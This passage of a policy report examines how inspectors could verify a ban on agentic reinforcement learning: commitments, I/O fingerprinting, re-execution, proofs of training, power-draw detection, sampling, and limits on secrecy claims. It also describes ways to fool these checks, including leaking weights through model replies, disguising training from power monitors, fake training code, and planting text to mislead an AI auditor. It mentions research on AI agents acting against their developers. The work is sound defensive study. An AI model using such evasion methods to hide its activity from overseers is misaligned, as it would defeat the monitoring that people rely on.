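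In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes a version that uses radiographic film. The host puts the inverse image of a genuine warhead on two films and seals each film in a box. One box goes behind a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and the other behind the warhead under test, and radiation passes through each object onto its film. If the object matches the inverse image, its own image cancels the inverse and leaves a flat grey that looks the same for every design.

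The inspector decides at random which film goes behind which object. A cheating host might prepare one film to match a fake, but the inspector has an even chance of putting that film behind the genuine warhead, where an image would appear. Over ten rounds with fresh films, the host's chance of escaping detection every time falls to 1 in 1,024. Film also has no electronics for either side to rig. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a system that researchers have since built on this principle.

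Cryptographers have also tried to make record-keeping work without shared trust. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads in which neither country has to rely entirely on the other's encryption standards. The prototype combines different functions for locking the records, including the Russian standard, GOST.

The film method does not transfer directly to AI. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, so comparing two of them is informative, but every training run is different and there is no agreed genuine example to compare it with. An AI inspector would have to test for particular properties, as the plutonium box does, which leaves the problem of trusting the box.

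### Fixing the records before anyone checks them

The weekly deposit of digital fingerprints, which cryptographers call commitments, would stop the host from changing a record after learning that inspectors want to see it.

A developer can deposit one short code that stands for millions of files. It computes a fingerprint of each file, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one code remains. Later it can reveal a single file, along with the few intermediate codes that prove the file was part of the original set. *OVIG* (2026) applies this to training that one company carries out for another. The company doing the training commits to its saved states before the auditors choose which intervals to check, so it cannot replace those states afterwards.

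Commitments to files do not show what the computers did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway fingerprints all the data that passes through it and sends only the fingerprints to inspectors. Inspectors can later ask the developer to produce the data behind any fingerprint and show that it came from declared work.

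The gateway also partly solves the problem of the sealed box, because the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signal, so the host can confirm that only fingerprints leave, and the inspectors can confirm that the host has not altered them. When the gateway needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two.

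The main weakness is that a developer could hide information in a model's ordinary replies to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway also only makes the results of a forbidden run harder to remove from the building and cannot stop the run itself.

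Commitments to files use standard software, so developers could start making them now. The gateway exists only as a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test whether the records are true by having some of the training repeated. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each. Inspectors choose a random sample of segments. For each one, a computer loads the starting checkpoint, the data and the code, repeats the training, and compares the result with the ending checkpoint. If they match closely, the declared code and data do lead from the starting checkpoint to the ending one.

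The computer that does this needs access to the whole recipe, so it must be sealed too. Baker and colleagues suggest building small "trusted clusters" for this. The inspectors would supply, secure and operate the chips, while the host would control the outer room, supervise the operators and let only a short result leave the building. The host might need to put a large metal cage around the cluster to block radio signals. If the recipe were classified, the responsible agency would also have to approve copying it to the cluster, and the operators might need clearances.

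Inspectors would rather not depend on chips from the host's suppliers, because those chips might contain hidden functions, but the same code can give slightly different results on different hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the host to convert its code for the inspectors' chips. Simulating the host's chips in software would be practical only for very small checks; one expert they interviewed estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times.

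Some recent AI chips have a built-in alternative called Confidential Computing, which lets several parties combine encrypted data that only one approved program can use. Britain's AISI has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined. It may be good enough between a company and a friendly government, but rivals would take a big risk by relying on it. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind, and hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture.

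A matching result does not rule out every fraud. A developer could submit "training" code that only copies finished weights from a file disguised as data. It could also join records from different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the one false join. Baker and colleagues recommend checking every segment with tests that take little computation, to catch false joins. They also recommend a verifiably random order for the training data, which defeats any attack that needs the data in a particular sequence.

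Random ordering doesn't work for most agentic reinforcement learning, because the model produces the episodes during training and nobody can shuffle them in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking instead that the developer did not generate the episodes in a way that would help an attack, which requires much more judgement than checking a shuffled list. The developer would also have to record every reply from the tools and simulated workplaces, because they may not respond the same way twice.

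Small random differences between runs are becoming less of an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

Researchers have tried re-execution only in limited experiments, and no two rival states have built a trusted cluster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research before anyone could use them. Re-execution still looks like the most practical of the methods that test the records themselves, because it takes little computing power and much of the remaining work is ordinary security engineering.

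### Cryptographic proofs of training

A mathematical proof of training would make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The developer would train the model and generate the proof on its own machines, and the inspectors would check the proof themselves. *ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such proofs for XGBoost, a simpler machine learning method based on decision trees, defines three guarantees. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, a developer without a matching dataset and model cannot, and the proof reveals nothing about the dataset or model beyond the commitments.

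To make a proof, the developer commits to its data and weights and translates each training step into a very large set of equations. It then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The equations have to cover every intermediate value in the calculation, and they use arithmetic that AI chips are poorly suited to.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters currently takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. That step uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small add-on to the model, so a step of full training would probably be harder to prove. At the same ratio, proving 3% of a run would take 30 times as much computing as the entire run, while re-executing that 3% would take 3% as much.

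Memory is also a problem. In tests by Xia and colleagues, one step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 45 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte chip. The step took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte chip.

Agents would take longer to check, because the developer would also have to prove that the model generated each episode. One prover that Xia and colleagues list handles at most 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, so an episode of 50,000 tokens would take nearly five hours. However, the software vendor Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would cut the time to about 16 minutes. Proving times may therefore fall quickly, and anyone designing an inspection should check them again before ruling proofs out.

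Some proofs avoid repeating the training steps. Xia and colleagues describe a system for proving that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The work required doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but the proof has the same limits as testing a finished model. Another system, ZkAudit, comes closer to what an inspector needs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request the result of any function of the secret data and weights, with a proof that the developer calculated it correctly.

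Research prototypes can already produce proofs of training for small models and single fine-tuning steps. Proving a large agentic training run would take far too much computation, but an inspector might already be able to use a proof to answer a narrow question about a few important steps.

### Inferring the workload from outside

Re-execution and proofs both start from what the developer declares. Inspectors also need to know whether the chips did anything else, and external measurements, such as power use, can help without revealing the training method. Training and inference (running a model without changing it) use power in different patterns. A training step ends with an update to the weights, during which the chip briefly draws less power.

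*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the built-in sensors of nine types of chip to identify training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads. The operator's own software reports the sensor readings, so an inspector could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering.

A separate sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The most effective disguise, mixing small LoRA updates with ordinary inference, cut detection to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a check for a short dip in power raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises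 they tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the declared work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a detector to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the recording had to contain only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples he used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed every episode of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He points out that warhead inspectors face the same difficulty in proving that their reference warhead is genuine.

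These studies test ways to tell whether a chip is training, but an inspector checking a ban on agents needs to know what kind of training it is. None of them lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. It may be unusually hard to recognise, because the model spends much of its time generating episodes, which is inference, and updates its weights only occasionally. From outside, that could look much like the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with.

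Network traffic might reveal more. In a large reinforcement-learning run, the chips that update the weights usually have to keep sending new versions to the chips that generate episodes. Baker and colleagues propose sampling the data that passes between chips or servers. Recording all the traffic at a single point would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the inspectors could keep only a small part. Nobody yet knows how to reliably work out from such traffic what program produced it.

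Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic between groups of chips. Groups of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that large training runs exchange. This would not prevent a small agentic run within one group.

Power measurements are also a poor guide to the amount of hidden computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that, in the worst case, a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at its declared precision. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. In their experiments, a disguised workload hid work equal to 41% of that capacity. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and the operator accepts several other restrictions, the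 worst case falls to 5.9%. If the same share applied to the 100,000-chip data centre described earlier, it would still allow a hidden run over 90 days of more than ten times the proposed limit of 10^24 operations.

Workload inference has worked well in the laboratory, but mostly on single chips or small groups of chips, with operators who did not keep adapting to the detector. For now it is better suited to helping inspectors decide where to look than to proving a violation.

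### Turning the rule into a test

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show only that the declared code ran on the declared data. Someone would still have to write rules for what counts as agentic reinforcement learning, precise enough for a machine to apply to code that no inspector may read. Baker and colleagues treat writing such rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

One check on the structure of training code requires the code to calculate an error, work out how each weight contributed to it, and adjust the weights by a simple formula. This should expose code that only copies in finished weights. But ordinary imitation training and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, both fit this structure, so the check cannot distinguish between them. ZkAudit can run any function on the secret data, but it leaves a similar gap because the auditor has to supply the function.

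There seems to be no published test for agentic reinforcement learning. A simple version could put three questions to each segment in the sample:

1. Did the model generate the training episodes itself? The program gives the recorded text to the declared checkpoint and measures how likely that model was to write it.
2. Did any episode contain more than 50 actions without human approval? The program counts every tool call and command, and joins episodes that continue the same task.
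3. Did success change the model? The program repeats the weight update with altered scores and checks whether the new weights come out differently. (Baker and colleagues suggest similar experiments for detecting false records.)

If all three answers are yes, the segment breaks the rule. If a record is missing, the program reports that it could not determine the answer. Only the result leaves the trusted cluster. Avalon would fail, but a coding tool rewarded for proposing one correction would pass because its episodes are short.

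The test would make mistakes in both directions, and some are easy to predict.

| Training method | Result | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A model designs a molecule in 200 small additions and earns a reward for the final design | Breaks the rule | Flags a narrow tool, because each addition counts as an action |
| A model imitates recordings of another company's agent | Passes | Misses an agent that learned without rewards |
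| A developer keeps an agent's successful episodes and later trains on them by imitation | Passes | Misses a reward that acted before this segment began |
| A model writes one script that runs 200 commands | Passes | Counts 200 actions as one |
| A program automatically approves every fortieth action | Passes | Mistakes software for a human supervisor |

Some of these errors have technical fixes. The program could count the commands inside scripts, although it would then flag some ordinary data-processing tools. It could accept only approvals that a named person had signed with a cryptographic key. The molecule designer could go on a list of exempt environments if inspectors could confirm what it did.

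Whether to ban imitation is mainly a policy question, and negotiators should settle it before engineers write the test. If a treaty bans agentic reinforcement learning but lets developers train models to imitate agents, developers can legally obtain much of the forbidden ability. If the treaty also bans imitation, the test needs to examine the data manifest and limit the share of agentic examples.

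A developer that knows the limit is 50 actions can also design its training to stay at 49. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some details of a verification method and keep others confidential. The way the program links episodes together might be kept confidential, but the limit should be public, because an honest developer needs it to know whether it is complying.

Both sides should test the program on published recipes before applying it to a secret one. They could check that it flags Avalon and passes several well-understood narrow tools, and measure how often it gets individual segments wrong. These tests would expose no secrets, but they would not show how the program handles deliberate deception, so each side should also have a team try to fool it.

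An AI auditor could replace the fixed program. It could read the secret reward code, investigate anything odd and return a short answer. Its operators could then erase its memory. Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI systems would be reliable enough for this. Both sides would have to trust the auditing model, and a dishonest developer could plant text in the files it reads to mislead it.

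### How many segments to check

Suppose a training run has 10,000 segments and 1% of them, or 100, break the rule. A randomly chosen segment follows the rule with probability 0.99. The probability that 300 randomly chosen segments all follow it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only ten segments break the rule, that chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 2,600 segments, more than a quarter of the run, to get back to 95%.

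If the test misses three in ten violating segments, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 88%. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of compliant segments has a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm in 300 checks of a compliant run. A single alarm would then be very weak evidence of a violation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance of an alarm in a compliant run would be only about 3%. Inspectors who cannot get the rate that low need the right to examine each flagged segment more closely.

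The calculation also assumes that the host lets inspectors check any segment. Suppose the host withholds 20% of the segments on security grounds, and all 100 violations are among those 2,000. Inspectors will find no violations in the other 8,000, whether they check 300 of them or all of them, so their results will look the same as those from an honest developer.

To prevent this, the two sides should choose the sample before the host withholds anything. The host commits to all 10,000 segments and marks the ones it considers secret, but leaves them on the list. The two sides then draw 300 segments from the full list, using a joint random draw like the one in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. On average, 60 of the chosen segments will be secret and three will break the rule. The host must mark its secrets before the draw, because otherwise it could claim secrecy for only the three that break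 the rule.

Inspectors who draw from the full list can see that they are unable to examine a fifth of their sample, the 60 secret segments. They cannot tell whether those segments contain a violation, so they cannot honestly report that the run complied. A third party with the necessary clearance could then check the 60 segments, or supervise the program while it checked them. Violations make up 5% of the secret part, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

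| Procedure, with all 100 violations in the secret part | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| Host withholds 2,000 segments; inspectors sample 300 of the rest | 0% |
| Host withholds 2,000 segments; inspectors check all of the rest | 0% |
| Sample of 300 from the full list; nobody checks the 60 secret segments | 0%, with 60 visible gaps |
| Same sample; a third party checks 30 of the 60 | 79% |
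| Same sample; a third party checks all 60 | 95% |

The last two figures assume an honest third party. If there were a one-in-five chance that it would cover up what it found, 95% would become 76%. Inspectors could test the third party as Kimpson recommends testing a monitor, by mixing in a few segments that they know break the rule and seeing whether it reports them. The planted segments would have to resemble the secret ones closely, or a dishonest third party could tell them apart and report only the planted ones. Inspectors who have never seen the secret segments would find it hard to make such close matches without the host's help.

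## How to test and limit a secrecy claim

Checking withheld records through a third party is slow and works only if both sides trust that party, so an inspection goes better when the host withholds little. Several laws and contracts limit secrecy claims by requiring the claimant to give a reason, show the item to a trusted reader or accept an end date. An inspection agreement can borrow these rules. Two disputes in 2026 also suggest how much a government or a company can still withhold.

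### Limits in the American classification order

The 2009 order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. Outsiders can rarely prove an official's motive, so an inspection agreement could instead require the host to show in some way whether it broke the rule being inspected, even when it claims secrecy.

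The order also sets up an internal challenge procedure, under which people with authorised access are expected to challenge a classification they believe in good faith to be wrong. Agencies must protect them from retaliation and give the case to an impartial official or panel. An agency should answer within 60 days. After 120 days without an answer, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main security departments and the National Archives. This panel has released at least some of what an agency wanted to keep secret in most of the documents it has reviewed. But most of those documents were older records that researchers had asked for, and people tend to appeal the doubtful cases, so the panel's record is weak evidence of how often agencies are wrong overall.

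An inspector without a clearance cannot use this procedure, because only people already allowed to see the item can. Anyone can ask an agency to review a document for declassification, but the agency has a year to decide. An agreement should therefore let inspectors challenge an item based on its description alone and require a decision within days.

Another provision lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to ask for government records. But they must decide document by document, under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. An inspection agreement could similarly require a named senior official to sign for each item that becomes secret after the host receives notice.

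Officials must also try to set a date or event that ends the secrecy. For training methods, an event such as another developer publishing the same technique is often the better choice. If no such event occurs, the claim could lapse after a year unless the host gives new reasons for it.

### Redaction clauses in AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years.

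As passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act allowed two state offices to request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rework it along the lines of California's law, so anyone relying on this clause should check the amended text.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to them require it.

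| Text | Who sees the full version | Must the developer explain redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody automatically | Yes, in the published document |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Two state offices on request, except for what federal law protects | No |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, except for what national security law protects | Not in the public summary |

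None of these texts requires a developer to publish its reward code or list of training environments, so they are useful for an inspection mainly as models for drafting. A good clause would combine California's duty to explain with a regulator who reads the full version, as in Europe.

The exceptions for federal and national security law would matter in an inspection because if the US government classified part of a report or put it under export control, an American company could no longer show that part to the AI Office, even if it had signed an agreement to do so. California's law has a different gap, because it lets a developer cite national security without a government order. An inspection agreement should accept a national-security claim only if a named official has made it, and treat every other secrecy claim as a trade-secret claim.

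### The request for the White House framework

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, tried to obtain the unpublished White House framework for reviewing new AI models. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent to four agencies on 7 August 2026, asked for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it and an itemised list of anything the agencies withheld. The group sued on 1 September, arguing in its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

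Within about two weeks the government released 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the first 20 pages. Readers learned little more than that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

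Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. Such an index, known as a Vaughn index, lists each withheld record and the legal ground for withholding it. This one contained:

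- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The government based its secrecy claim over the framework on national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of advice within the executive branch. It said the partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

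The national-security ground is puzzling because that exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The seven pages may include the classified threshold, or officials may have classified the document later. If they did so after 7 August, the rule on late claims applied, and a court could ask which senior official approved the decision. The government also said it could not separate out any part for release, which is a strong claim about a seven-page document, since officials are supposed to mark which passages are classified. A judge could settle the matter by reading the pages in private, although American judges usually defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November.

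An outside reader can still conclude from the index that a written framework exists and that officials were naming partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished it. The reader cannot tell which models it covers or what it requires. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies that attended the August briefings know more, but an inspector could not confirm from public records that any of them had followed the rules.

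The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead to the director of the NSA both setting the classified standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside can then catch a mistake. Publishing the framework would not solve that problem if the threshold stayed secret.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, gave outsiders access and then limited what they could publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and took no payment.

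METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes its redaction terms. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

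Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published part of their case rests mainly on a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

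An outside reader can therefore check that the benchmarks are consistent with a large acceleration, but not whether the hidden evidence strengthens the case or merely agrees with it. The reader also cannot judge how long the acceleration will last, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out this redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but still thought the access was worth having on these terms and suggested that Congress should obtain the full report.

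METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's best guess in the private version was slightly under two, and it suspected that the true figure was lower. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out an important doubt, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models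 in July was low.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. However, almost any useful fact about a company's research could help a competitor, so the company could use this reason to remove almost anything useful. An agreement that accepts this reason should require the company to justify each redaction separately.

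Other METR reviews involved much less redaction. For a review of a different Anthropic risk report in March, METR (2026) received five passages that the company had cut from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing else important to its conclusions is missing, except where the text notes it. Those reports dealt mainly with the danger that AI agents might act against their developers, a subject that involves fewer commercial secrets than the pace of research. A company that redacts heavily on one subject is not necessarily becoming less open in general.

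For an inspector, the most useful part of METR's terms is the right to disclose that evidence is missing and that a conclusion depends on it. Otherwise, a company could remove the evidence without readers noticing. This right came from an agreement with one company, so an inspection law would have to create it for everyone.

### Signs that a claim is too broad

Each of the following signs is a reason to ask another question. All of them also occur in honest organisations.

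| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The host claims secrecy only after someone requests an inspection | Nobody had needed to review the files before | Who decided, on what date, and for which items? |
| The host withholds a whole category, such as all reward code | The items reveal more together than separately, or sorting them takes time | Can inspectors see a list and a random few? |
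| Someone else has already published the method | The host's version contains an unpublished improvement | Which part differs from the published version? |
| The public version is more reassuring than the private one | The authors shortened an uncertain estimate | Would the missing words change a reader's conclusion? |
| The host has shown the item to customers or partners | They needed it and signed confidentiality terms | Could an inspector sign the same terms? |
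| The host gives several legal grounds at once | Lawyers may lose a ground they don't raise early | Which ground would be enough by itself? |

The third sign is probably the easiest to check, because much of the method for agentic training is public. If a company claims that training on long episodes with a reward at the end is secret, an inspector can point to the published recipe for Avalon. The company could reply that its secret is how it keeps training stable over thousands of steps. It could then black out that part of the code and show the rest.

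Secrecy claims made after a developer learns of an inspection need more care. Suppose a developer marks 40 files as secret the day after it receives notice. If the files come from every part of the training run and include settings that engineers had shared freely for months, the developer may be trying to obstruct the inspection. If they all come from one project with a defence customer, the developer's lawyers may simply have noticed that the files should have been marked earlier. Dated access records would help inspectors tell the difference.

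### Whether every reviewer is another possible leak

The argument against outside review is that every additional reader can be bribed, hacked or careless, and nobody can make a training method secret again after a leak. Reviewers who visit several companies are also attractive targets, since a spy who recruited one could learn the methods of all those companies.

The risk a reviewer adds depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and adding five reviewers hardly changes it. With ten people, the chance is about 1.0%, and adding five reviewers raises it to about 1.5%. A company therefore has a good reason to keep reviewers away from a secret that only ten people know, but a poor one if half its engineers can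 open the document that contains it.

Reviewers can also improve security. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security and agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Careful handling of information further reduces the risk of leaks. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information within a closed group even inside the organisation. An inspectorate could adopt similar levels and have its staff read the most sensitive items only on the host's premises.

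On balance, the risk of leaks justifies limiting the number of reviewers but not excluding them all. A standing panel of people with security clearances could read disputed items on behalf of everyone else. It could have three members: one nominated by the inspectorate, one by the agency claiming secrecy, and a chair acceptable to both. The panel would have ten working days to uphold the claim, reject it, or order the host to provide a substitute. American judges already approve such substitutes in criminal trials under a 1980 law that lets them accept an unclassified summary in place of classified evidence.

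Finding independent members would be harder. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the classified tests of AI models. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. But many depend on the Defense Department, so they are better suited to reviewing a company's claims than the department's. Congress or another body outside the department should fund and appoint any panel that reviews claims about military programs. For a treaty, the host government would also have to agree to admit members from other countries.

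### A verdict for an incomplete inspection

When the host has withheld something, inspectors need more options than a simple pass or fail. They could choose between three verdicts:

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The inspectors, or a cleared panel reporting to them, have checked everything that could change the answer |
| Compliant as far as seen | Everything they checked follows the rule, and the withheld part is known to be too small for a violation of the size the rule is meant to prevent |
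| Unable to determine | The withheld part could contain such a violation, or nobody can establish how large it is |

If the inspectors find a violation in what they saw, the host has broken the rule, whatever it withheld. The inspectors should attach a list of the withheld items to every verdict. The agreement should also require a further step after a verdict of "unable to determine", such as a panel review within a month. Otherwise, a host could break the rule, withhold the evidence and face no consequences.

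Suppose an American law forbids training on tasks of more than 50 actions without human approval, but exempts such training if it uses fewer than 10^24 operations. A company says its new coding model complies. The training run took 20 million chip-hours and used 100 environments. The company opens 99 of them to inspectors without clearances, who find that no task allows more than 20 actions. It withholds the last one, along with its reward code and episodes, because engineers built it from the results of a classified hacking test.

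According to the compute log, which the inspectors have checked against the site's total chip use, the withheld environment took 2% of the run, or 400,000 chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that is about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the limit. The verdict is "compliant as far as seen" rather than "compliant", because the inspectors have not seen whether the work in that environment was agentic, and even a small amount of training can add to a model's skills. If a cleared panel opens the environment and finds a limit of 30 actions, the inspectors can raise the verdict to "compliant".

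If the withheld environment had taken 30% of the run, it could have used more than eight times the permitted amount. The verdict would then be "unable to determine", even with the other 99 environments open to inspection. The date on the secrecy marking would help the inspectors decide how urgently to call the panel, but it would not change the verdict. A marking from the week of the hacking test would fit the company's explanation, but a senior official would have to explain one from the day after the inspection notice.
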